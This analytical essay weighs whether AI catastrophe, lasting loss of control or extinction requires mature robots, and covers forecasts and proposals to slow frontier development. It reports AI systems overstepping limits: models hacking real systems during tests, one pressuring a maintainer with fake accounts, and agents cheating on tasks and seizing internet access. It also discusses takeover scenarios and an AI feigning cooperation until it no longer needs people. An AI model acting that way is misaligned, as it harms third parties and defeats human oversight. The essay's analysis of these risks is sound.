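AI that could carry on without people may be five years away or fifty. On the power reading of the practical singularity argument, an intelligence explosion could come sooner but wouldn't be dangerous until robots, chip factories and energy had matured. Whether that is right depends on which of three dangers is meant. The first is severe damage, on the scale of a large war or pandemic, that still leaves people in charge of the recovery. The second is a permanent loss of control, in which nearly everyone survives but people can no longer correct, replace or switch off the systems that make the important decisions. The third is human extinction.

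*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats AI takeover, highly destructive technologies and the concentration of power as separate challenges, but public warnings often combine them. In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave "maybe 20%" as the chance that misaligned AI (AI with aims its makers didn't intend) would stop people from living normally within a year. The figure, which Wennerberg (2026) quotes in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, covers death, enslavement and collateral damage from things like wars. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction alone above 10% within a decade. Proof that AI could not kill everyone before 2040 would show Hubinger's estimate to be wrong, but might hardly change Shlegeris's.

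### The case against extinction by 2030

Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, makes the best case for the power reading in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026). He has always assumed that machines could become better than the best humans at just about everything. He asks how and why such machines would kill nearly everyone. He complains that extinction scenarios devote tens of thousands of words to the computer science and only two or three vague paragraphs to the killing.

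Kaveh's main example is *AI 2027*. In its darker ending, a superintelligence called Consensus-1 covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and kills humanity in 2030 when people get in the way. Kaveh objects that hauling enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time. He also thinks that nobody could prepare a synchronised worldwide attack without being caught. In his view, *AI 2027* treats the physical world like a computer that an AI can hack. He adds that AI needs people to keep its machines running.

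A simple calculation supports his point about secrecy. If an attack required preparations at 500 sites, and each had an independent 1% chance of exposure, the chance that all 500 would stay secret would be about 0.7%. But Consensus-1 builds its factories openly and has to hide only its weapons. Secrecy would be a much smaller obstacle for an AI that people had already allowed to build an industry.

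The objection about materials is mostly about timing. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 has its factories and solar panels before it kills anyone, which is the order the practical singularity argument predicts. Kaveh is right to doubt that this could happen by 2030. If shipments of humanoid robots doubled every year from the 50,000 that Counterpoint expects for 2026, they would reach only 800,000 in 2030. His case for extending that doubt to "probably ever" is weaker, because a slow build-out still finishes eventually.

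Kaveh also rejects a popular comparison with chess. A weak player can be sure of losing to a much stronger one without knowing how, and some people expect to lose to a superintelligence in the same way. *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong post, similarly argues that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any a person could think of. Kaveh answers that the physical world has friction and material bottlenecks that a chessboard lacks. Even in chess, a grandmaster who starts without a queen and both rooks will usually lose to a good club player. So a superintelligence's chances depend on its starting resources as well as its intelligence, and companies and governments may keep giving it more resources.

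The LessWrong post was a reply to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin argues that if technology gives an attacker extraordinary new powers within a few years, it should give the defenders extraordinary powers too. He thinks an attempt to kill everyone with biological weapons would then be far from certain to succeed. The reply is that in *AI 2027* the defences would also come from AI, and the best AI systems have all formed a coalition, so they could fail to produce a crucial defence or produce a bad one.

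Who is right in this exchange depends on whether the leading AI systems would work together against people. Buterin's defence is plausible if rival companies and countries have systems that check one another, but it fails if they all depend on systems with the same hostile aim. Robots and chip factories matter little here, because an AI could be dangerous without them if it controlled the defences, or fairly safe with them if other AI systems kept it in check.

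Extinction is also much harder to bring about than a catastrophe. Vermeer (2025), in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, argued that a little mathematics shows it wouldn't be easy. With more than eight billion people alive, a disaster that killed 99.99% of them would be far worse than anything in recorded history but would still leave over 800,000 survivors. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, similarly tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, while insisting that AI is already doing harm and carries many real risks.

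### What an AI would lose by killing people

Kaveh's point that AI needs people raises the question of whether an AI that killed them would also destroy itself. *KILL ALL HUMANS...and then what?*, an interactive model on the web, explores this with three quantities: human industry (H), machine industry that runs without people (M), and working computers (C). Human industry follows the equation

dH/dt = r·H·(1 − H) − D·H

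where r is how fast people rebuild and D is how strongly the AI disrupts them. H is 1 when industry is at full capacity. If D stays constant and below r, human industry settles at 1 − D/r. With r = 0.5 and D = 0.2, for example, it settles at 60% of capacity, which would be severe and lasting damage. If D is as large as r or larger, human industry declines towards zero.

The AI's own growth depends on the industry it is attacking. In the model, machine industry grows in proportion to the number of working computers multiplied by the industrial support available from people and machines. The number of working computers also gradually adjusts to that support, so halving the support eventually cuts the pace of building to a quarter. An AI that attacks too early loses the computers it runs on ("joint collapse" in the model). If it waits until machine industry can sustain itself, it can survive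 without people.

The numbers in the model are illustrative, so it can't show how likely any of this is. It does clarify why an AI that depended on people, planned ahead and wanted to survive would have reason to keep them alive for now and to help them build robots. An AI that was waiting until it no longer needed people might look just like one that was cooperating.

An AI's dependence on people offers less protection if the AI misjudges how much it needs them or has aims that don't require it to survive. It offers no protection from people who use AI as a weapon, because they would still have the rest of human industry to live on. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) is more afraid of people who use AI to oppress, hurt and kill others than of AI wiping out humanity.

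### Acting through people

An AI without robots can still get things done in the physical world if people believe it, work for it or take its advice. Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is more important because it shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they say they think.

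But giving money is very different from helping with an attack, and covert persuasion seems to be much less effective than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21 points. A one-point shift could decide a very close election, but the experiment measured policy opinions, not votes.

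If only open persuasion works, other people have a chance to notice it and argue back. That is reassuring about an AI that tries to secretly change the minds of a whole population, but less so about one that needs only a few helpers. Suppose an AI approached a million people and one in ten thousand agreed to do something harmful. It would have 100 helpers, but the other 999,900 people would have refused and might report it. As with Lee's suspicious factory workers, safety would depend far more on what those people did than on the state of robotics.

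Payment and advice require less persuasion. An AI that pays people for ordinary work, as one of Lee's readers imagined, only needs them to want the money. If a chief executive already relies on an AI's recommendations, the AI may only have to recommend something. The persuasion experiments don't measure what people would do for a wage, or how often they would check advice that had usually been right.

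### Acting through computers

An AI could also damage things that already run on software. Duncan (2026), in *Who Owns the Machines?*, considers cheap AI-powered hacking of brittle infrastructure a more serious danger than a rogue superintelligence. Events in autumn 2026 gave this worry some support. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 breach reports in the first 16 days of October, roughly eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

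People were behind these attacks and used AI as a tool. The British agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Data theft is also much less serious than a power grid failure that lasts for months. The attacks show that AI makes existing kinds of harm more common without any new robots, but not that it can yet cause a catastrophe this way.

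In other cases, the AI systems themselves went further than anyone had asked. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in the summer of 2026 in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reported a similar case at Meta.

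A test by the UK AI Security Institute is more worrying because the model pressured a person as well as attacking software. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. The institute says no harm resulted. It had switched off the model's cyber safeguards for the test, and newer Claude models attacked less often.

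*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of that name, describes a longer series of incidents at OpenAI. According to the post, AI agents broke loose inside the company in May, reached the internet and began hacking other companies in July. Citing Patel, it adds that successive groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources and internet access. The post is a campaigning document, and its writers believe that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Even by their account, each group was wiped out before the next began.

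These incidents weaken the power reading in one respect, by showing that AI systems can enter computers without permission, and sometimes do, while robots are still clumsy. But no model has shown that it could keep control of important systems once their owners were determined to get them back.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, Franzen reports. An AI that did so would still need electricity from power stations that people maintain. People could shut it down by cutting the power, but they might have to cut off hospitals, banks and food distributors too. The AI's dependence on people would help them win in the end, but it wouldn't prevent severe damage before then.

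### Control without replacing anyone

An AI could also come to control an institution while people still did most of the work. Suppose a bank lets an AI decide on loans, and its staff overrule one decision in ten. The AI improves, and after a few years they overrule one in a thousand. By then, the employees who knew how to judge a loan have retired or left. The bank still has managers, cashiers and cleaners, but nobody in it can tell whether the AI is making good decisions.

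One bank can recover from this by hiring loan officers from another. That is harder if every bank has done the same, or if any bank that went back to human judgement would lose customers to the rest. If the same thing happened in ministries, armies and courts, people might no longer be able to change course, even though no AI had attacked anyone. The web model of human and machine industry includes a preset called "Gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence without a sudden collapse.

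Narayanan thinks people can prevent this without checking every task, provided they can oversee the overall process at enough points and they invest in human understanding and in methods of controlling AI. He sees a fully closed loop of self-improvement as the point where the balance could break, because it would remove people from the process. The bank example shows that people can also lose control while formally still involved, if they approve whatever the AI proposes.

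The same thing could happen in the society Lee imagines, where people have handed all the decisions to AI but the AI still depends on tens of millions of human workers. The miners and mechanics there would be working for the AI. Human rulers have always depended on other people's labour too, as kings did on the farmers they ruled.

Farmers could revolt, though, and workers could stop running an AI's power stations. Robots that replaced them would remove that leverage. AI therefore probably wouldn't need mature robots to gain control, but they would make humans' loss of control much harder to reverse. This is a better reason to watch robotics than the claim that nothing dangerous can happen without robots. However, it assumes that the workers would realise what had happened and could act together, even if the AI ran the systems they used to communicate.

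Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, seems to think that AI could take control well before robots mature. According to Mowshowitz, he said in November that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. Nobody expects a large robot workforce by then, so his warning makes sense only if a takeover could rely on computers, existing machines and human labour. This is one expert's forecast, and the public record of 2026 shows no AI with lasting control of even one institution.

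### Whether the harm needs an explosion

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith questioned the focus on explosions. He wrote that almost every conversation about AI safety he heard in San Francisco was about whether recursive self-improvement was near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. He still thought people should worry about AI. Two months earlier, in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026), he had written that the sceptics needed to be "properly scared".

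The three outcomes largely support his doubt. Each depends on what AI can do and what people let it control, and AI could become dangerously capable through years of steady human research. The table splits extinction into two cases because an AI that wanted to survive would need much more than one that didn't.

| Outcome | Enabling technologies it needs | Whether it needs an intelligence explosion |
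|---|---|---|
| Severe damage | None beyond existing computers, laboratories and human helpers | No |
| Lasting loss of control | None at the start, but robots and automated industry would make it much harder to reverse | No, since people could hand over control gradually |
| Extinction that the AI survives | All of them, from mines to chip factories and power plants | No, but an explosion could bring the technologies sooner |
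| Extinction that also ends the AI | Possibly none, if it had some other way to kill everyone | No |

The power reading is right about the third row, but wrong about severe damage and probably wrong about how a loss of control would begin. The last row is the most uncertain. Kaveh's doubts about secret global operations fully apply to it, but his points about building and maintaining a machine civilisation don't, because the AI in that row would not leave one behind.

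An explosion would still make all four outcomes harder to prevent. Smith accepts that a sudden one would outpace alignment research. Suppose that making a superintelligence safe takes five years of research, and that at today's pace somebody will build one in six years, leaving a year to spare. If an explosion made AI progress ten times as fast, the superintelligence would arrive in about seven months, and alignment research would have to move more than eight times as fast to finish in time.

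AI could speed up alignment research too, but perhaps by less. AI has improved fastest at work that a computer can check, and nobody has a test as clear as pretraining loss for whether a model would stay honest once it was powerful enough to get away with lying. In a September post that Smith quotes, Hubinger, who works on this problem, wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

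## When precautions should begin

If Anthropic still has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, it matters how soon anyone will need such a plan. The last premise of the practical singularity argument is that people can wait, because they will see robots, chip factories and power stations improve early enough to respond. A version of this premise is more than ten years old.

### Overpopulation on Mars

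In an interview early in 2015 in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said he saw no "realistic path" from the AI of the day to machines that would turn on people. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In the fuller quotation in a forum post, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, he accepted that Mars might be badly overcrowded in hundreds of years but thought it "just not productive to work on that right now". Higginbotham's *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016) reports that he repeated the comparison at a conference that year, where he was more concerned about jobs. In the version that Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne quote in *AI's Promise and Risks* (2017), he added that "we'll have plenty of time to figure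 it out".

The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that a distant risk can still call for immediate concern. When to start depends on both when the danger arrives and how long the solution takes. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in fifty years, nobody would say it was too soon to worry. Russell also thought the comparison with Mars was misleading, because nobody was trying to move billions of people there, while companies were putting huge resources into making AI more capable. He suggested comparing AI to a plan to move everyone to Mars without working out what they would breathe.

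This answers Ng's claim that the danger is too remote to matter, but not his claim that nobody could usefully work on it yet. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, partly supports the second claim. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls for slower AI development but thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. The models of that time couldn't deceive anyone very well or act coherently in the world, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He finds current models enormously informative. Ng may therefore have been partly right about research in 2015, though people can develop laws and institutions without advanced models to study.

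### How early is early enough

Suppose safeguards take five years to build, and danger arrives two years after a visible milestone, such as the first factory that robots run without people. Work has to start three years before the milestone. If the milestone comes in 2032, the danger arrives in 2034 and the work has to begin in 2029. People who wait for the milestone before starting will finish in 2037, three years after the danger arrives.

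In general:

latest safe start = date of milestone + gap before the danger − time needed to prepare

Waiting for a milestone before starting to prepare is safe only if the preparation can be finished before severe damage occurs. Severe damage doesn't require mature robots, so it could come before the milestone of a robot-run factory. If it came two years earlier, five years of preparation would have to start seven years before the milestone.

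Nobody knows these dates in advance, so the decision depends on probabilities. An early start that costs $10 billion and has a one in ten chance of being necessary is worth the money if it would prevent more than $100 billion of damage in that case. Covid-19 cost the world far more than $100 billion. But the calculation assumes that early work is effective, which Ng doubted.

Amodei's point about bacteria complicates the timing. Perhaps two of the five years can go into laws, inspections and secure data centres, while the other three require experiments on the advanced models themselves. If those models appear only at the milestone, the safeguards will be a year late however early the rest of the work begins. Only a longer gap after the milestone can fix that, which is the best argument for slowing AI down as well as preparing for it.

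### Waiting for an alarm

Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people who wait to take precautions can't count on a clear signal to begin. He wrote that important technologies often seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to some of the scientists working on them. A commenter on MetaFilter replied that AI had the opposite problem, because people had been saying it was ten years away since before the commenter was born.

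Yudkowsky's essay opens with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm gets them out of the building because it makes leaving socially acceptable, and he expected no similar signal for AI.

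*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as skills that people once proposed as signs that general AI was close. AI acquired them, but people still didn't agree that general AI was close. The paper also gives a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of a possible alarm, if enough people agreed on it beforehand. AI won one in 2025, and most people carried on as before.

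In September 2026, something like an alarm did go off. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, in a post that soon appeared on 170 million screens. Smith reports that within days Barack Obama was urging Democrats to focus on AI risk and Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Elon Musk and Sam Altman agreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown.

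So Yudkowsky seems to have been too pessimistic about whether people would react, but he was right that they had no agreed threshold. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google over similar fears in 2023 and Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024, and Smith can't say why Coxon's resignation had so much more effect. A government that waits for a moment like this can't know whether it will come five years or five weeks before the danger. The public also became alarmed while robots were still clumsy, so capable robots were not the sign that alarmed them.

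### The cost of starting too early

Starting early also has drawbacks besides wasted money. Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor explain them in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet. In their view, it may transform society but remains a tool that people can control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

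They distinguish AI methods from applications and adoption. A new method has to become a product, and then a hospital or a bank has to reorganise its work around it. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect transformative effects to take decades. This adds a second source of delay to the practical singularity argument, which would remain even if the robots were ready.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Its main harms would then resemble those of earlier technologies under capitalism, such as inequality. Restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies would give those companies more power, and a flaw in one model could affect thousands of products that depend on it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means improving society's ability to cope with whatever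 happens, through measures such as early-warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protections, and AI tools for the people who defend software. They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal.

This is a good argument against irreversible measures but a weaker one for waiting. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and don't assign probabilities to the other outcomes, which are the main reason for precautions. Most houses never burn down, but people still insure them. Resilience also takes time to build, so the timing rule applies to it.

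Resilience also works better against some dangers than others. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, point out in *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* that developers can use a new model to find and fix software flaws before attackers get access to it. Nobody can patch human bodies against a new virus in the same way. In his introduction to the essay, Smith writes that he sees a substantial chance that AI will kill most people within a decade or two by designing such viruses.

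### Forecasts and how they have fared

The timing rule depends on forecasts, which changed sharply in November 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could take over AI research, will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026) in *'I was seriously wrong'*.

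The AI Futures Project's dates have moved both later and earlier. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* (2025), 2027 was their most likely single year, but their median dates were later. Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's programmers was later still, in late 2029, until the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved it up to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change. At that point even Kokotajlo gave only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, about 28 months away. Less than three months later, the new forecast put it at most 14 months away.

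The main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance by November. They then used several methods to make a new forecast. Extending recent trends in a straight line gives the second half of 2027, and extending staff estimates of their own productivity gives the middle of 2028. Keeping only the runs of their model that match METR's result gives February 2027.

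The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on METR's report or Anthropic's own data. If METR is wrong about Anthropic, several of the forecasts are wrong too. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warn of possible modelling errors, though they doubt that any would change the conclusion. Still, anyone who planned a two-year safety programme around the August forecast would have learned in November that they no longer had time to finish it, so even people who think the new dates are too early have reason to leave a margin.

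Earlier forecasts were mostly too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them, including his own:

| Forecast | What forecasters expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
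| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment (most forecasters) | None yet | None yet |

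Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that anyone who assumed that what the leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months would have done quite well. He attributes his own errors partly to misreading benchmark curves. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so an equal step from 10% may reach 20% rather than 12%.

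An anonymous scorecard, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), seems to show the opposite. Of the five prominent predictions it had settled by September, four had failed, including Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But it covers the most publicized predictions, often from company leaders, which Todd also found were too early. Another failed prediction was Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so he was wrong about the date more than the direction.

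The last row of Todd's table is the best evidence for the other side. Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve at tasks done on a computer, but they were right that the economy would hardly change yet, as one would expect from both the practical singularity argument and *AI as Normal Technology*. The table doesn't test how fast robots or chip factories will improve.

Forecasts of harm are much harder to score, and they vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades with an expert panel's estimates of a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Even a 2% chance could justify a lot of preparation, but halting a useful technology would be much harder to justify.

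### Whether the forecasts have any basis

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, of the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, sees no rational basis for concern. *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (Häggström, 2026) quotes at length from a video in which Hattiangadi calls the claim that AI will probably be smarter than people by 2030 "completely baseless". Hattiangadi argues that the claim depends on machines that can build machines smarter than people. But nobody can say which operations such a machine would have to carry out, because people don't know how to build a machine smarter than themselves either. If they did, they would already have built one.

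Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician and a colleague of Hattiangadi's, replies that the argument would rule out concern about any future technology, because all it uses about AI is that the technology doesn't exist yet. It would even rule out forecasts of economic growth, which depend on inventions that nobody has made yet. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. By Hattiangadi's standard, Häggström says, Rutherford was right, and the letter that Szilard and Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939 had no rational basis.

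Häggström is right about the general argument, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution is a direct counterexample to the step about operations. Nobody at OpenAI could have listed the steps of the solution beforehand, or people would have solved the problem themselves. The engineers only had to build a system that could search for those steps.

The nuclear example is weaker support than it seems. By August 1939 physicists had split uranium and found that it released more neutrons, so Einstein and Szilard had both a mechanism and measurements. The evidence for AI self-improvement in 2026 is stronger than the evidence for a nuclear chain reaction was in 1933, but weaker than it was in 1939. AI is measurably speeding up AI research, but nobody has shown that the loop can sustain itself. This evidence is enough to refute Hattiangadi's claim of "no rational basis", but not to establish a date of 2027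 or 2030.

Häggström also argues that people may not get a second attempt with a superintelligence, so they would have to prepare before they had seen one fail. By contrast, if an inventor dies in a plane crash, others can study the wreckage and build a better plane. His argument applies fully only to permanent disasters. Companies could learn from the hacking incidents of summer 2026, and Amodei's proposals are partly a response to them.

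### Which signs come early enough

The practical singularity argument recommends watching robots and factories. Other possible signs would show sooner but to fewer people:

| Sign | When it would show | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more of the work of AI research | Already showing in 2026 | AI companies and a few invited evaluators |
| Rounds of self-improvement get shorter | Before or during a software explosion | AI companies, unless governments require reports |
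| Robot production grows very fast | Probably after a software explosion | Anyone who follows shipments and factory construction |
| Factories run and rebuild themselves without people | Last | Nearly everyone |

Research automation is the earliest sign, but outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish to track it. Anthropic warns that full recursive self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Generation time should be easier to report, since it is calculated from dates, and Ord has proposed requiring companies to disclose it. The public can't work it out from product launches because, as Fist and Khan note, companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them.

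Robot production is far more public, although counts of shipments differ. It would give useful warning of an AI that could survive without people, which Cotra thinks could be five to ten years away and Lee about fifty, but little warning of a software explosion and perhaps none of an engineered virus. If robots suddenly became useful, the construction of new factories might give less than a year's warning, because a robot factory in China takes only six to nine months to build. Self-sufficient factories would be hard to miss, but human workers would have lost their leverage over AI by the time such factories existed.

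One option is to act on expected progress instead of waiting to observe it. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that can be met by either an observed or an expected speed-up. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, shortly before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

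A threshold based on a forecast lengthens the gap in the timing rule, because it takes effect before the danger arrives. But outsiders can check an observation more easily than a forecast, and a company could change its forecast to avoid expensive precautions. It would be safer to have someone outside the company make the forecast, or at least see the data behind it.

### Slowing development down

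Early warning helps only if people act on it. By late 2026, the most prominent proposal was "pacing the frontier". The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines this as moderating when AI above a given level of ability is developed in a country or worldwide. More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed a letter asking their government to support the tools needed to pace the frontier internationally.

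Amodei proposed three steps in September: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress for companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if companies spend it on alignment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds an outline for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland and colleagues want to go further, ideally with an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

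As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). If a round of self-improvement takes 90 days, a 14-day wait lengthens it to 104 days and slows self-improvement by about 13%. A wait of 60 to 90 days would slow it by 40% to 50%.

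The wait would matter more if rounds became very short. Even if training took no time, a company that always waited 14 days could complete only 26 rounds a year. By Ord's reasoning, that rules out a mathematical singularity, but an explosion would still be possible. If each round doubled ability, 26 rounds would multiply it by about 67 million. A 60- to 90-day wait would allow only four to six doublings a year, for a 16- to 64-fold gain. The 14-day wait is closer to a test of the idea than to a real limit, because existing models could also continue research during it.

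The company also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that this let it move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed over 18,000 security issues. This is some evidence that a delay can free up staff for useful work, although nobody has said how serious the issues were or how many the company would have fixed anyway.

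In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a political scientist who studies technology companies, doubts that the industry will restrain itself for long. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that banks accept supervisors because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. He argues that AI evaluators who earn a fifth of what the employees beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and that if the company's investors pay them more, they won't be independent. This reminds him of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at Enron.

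That is a strong objection to voluntary pacing, and Amodei partly answers it in his November outline by asking for laws. The objection doesn't show that slowing down is a mistake. A more basic problem with slowing down is that it delays things people need. Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a one-year delay would also lead to deaths.

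Fist and Khan favour preparing for a slowdown now but not starting one yet. They want governments to set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated AI research. Governments would encourage companies that crossed these thresholds to move staff and computing power into safety work and useful applications of existing AI. People who disagree about an intelligence explosion could still agree on such a threshold. Someone who believes that self-improvement will stall until robots mature gives up very little by accepting limits that apply only if it doesn't stall. Fist and Khan expect that, without preparation, frightened politicians will turn to cruder measures, such as a recently proposed ban on AI data centres.

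Their plan also includes extending the American lead in AI, to leave more time for managing the risks. One reader objected that this might mean speeding up the research that the plan is supposed to restrain. The same tension limits any company that slows down alone. Amodei calls his six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). If a company is three months ahead and loses the full 14 days with each 14-day wait, a rival will catch up after about six waits. A law could hold every American company to the same wait, but not companies in China. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a Superhuman AI Researcher, and perhaps the model itself, so part of the time gained by a slowdown would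 have to go into securing both.
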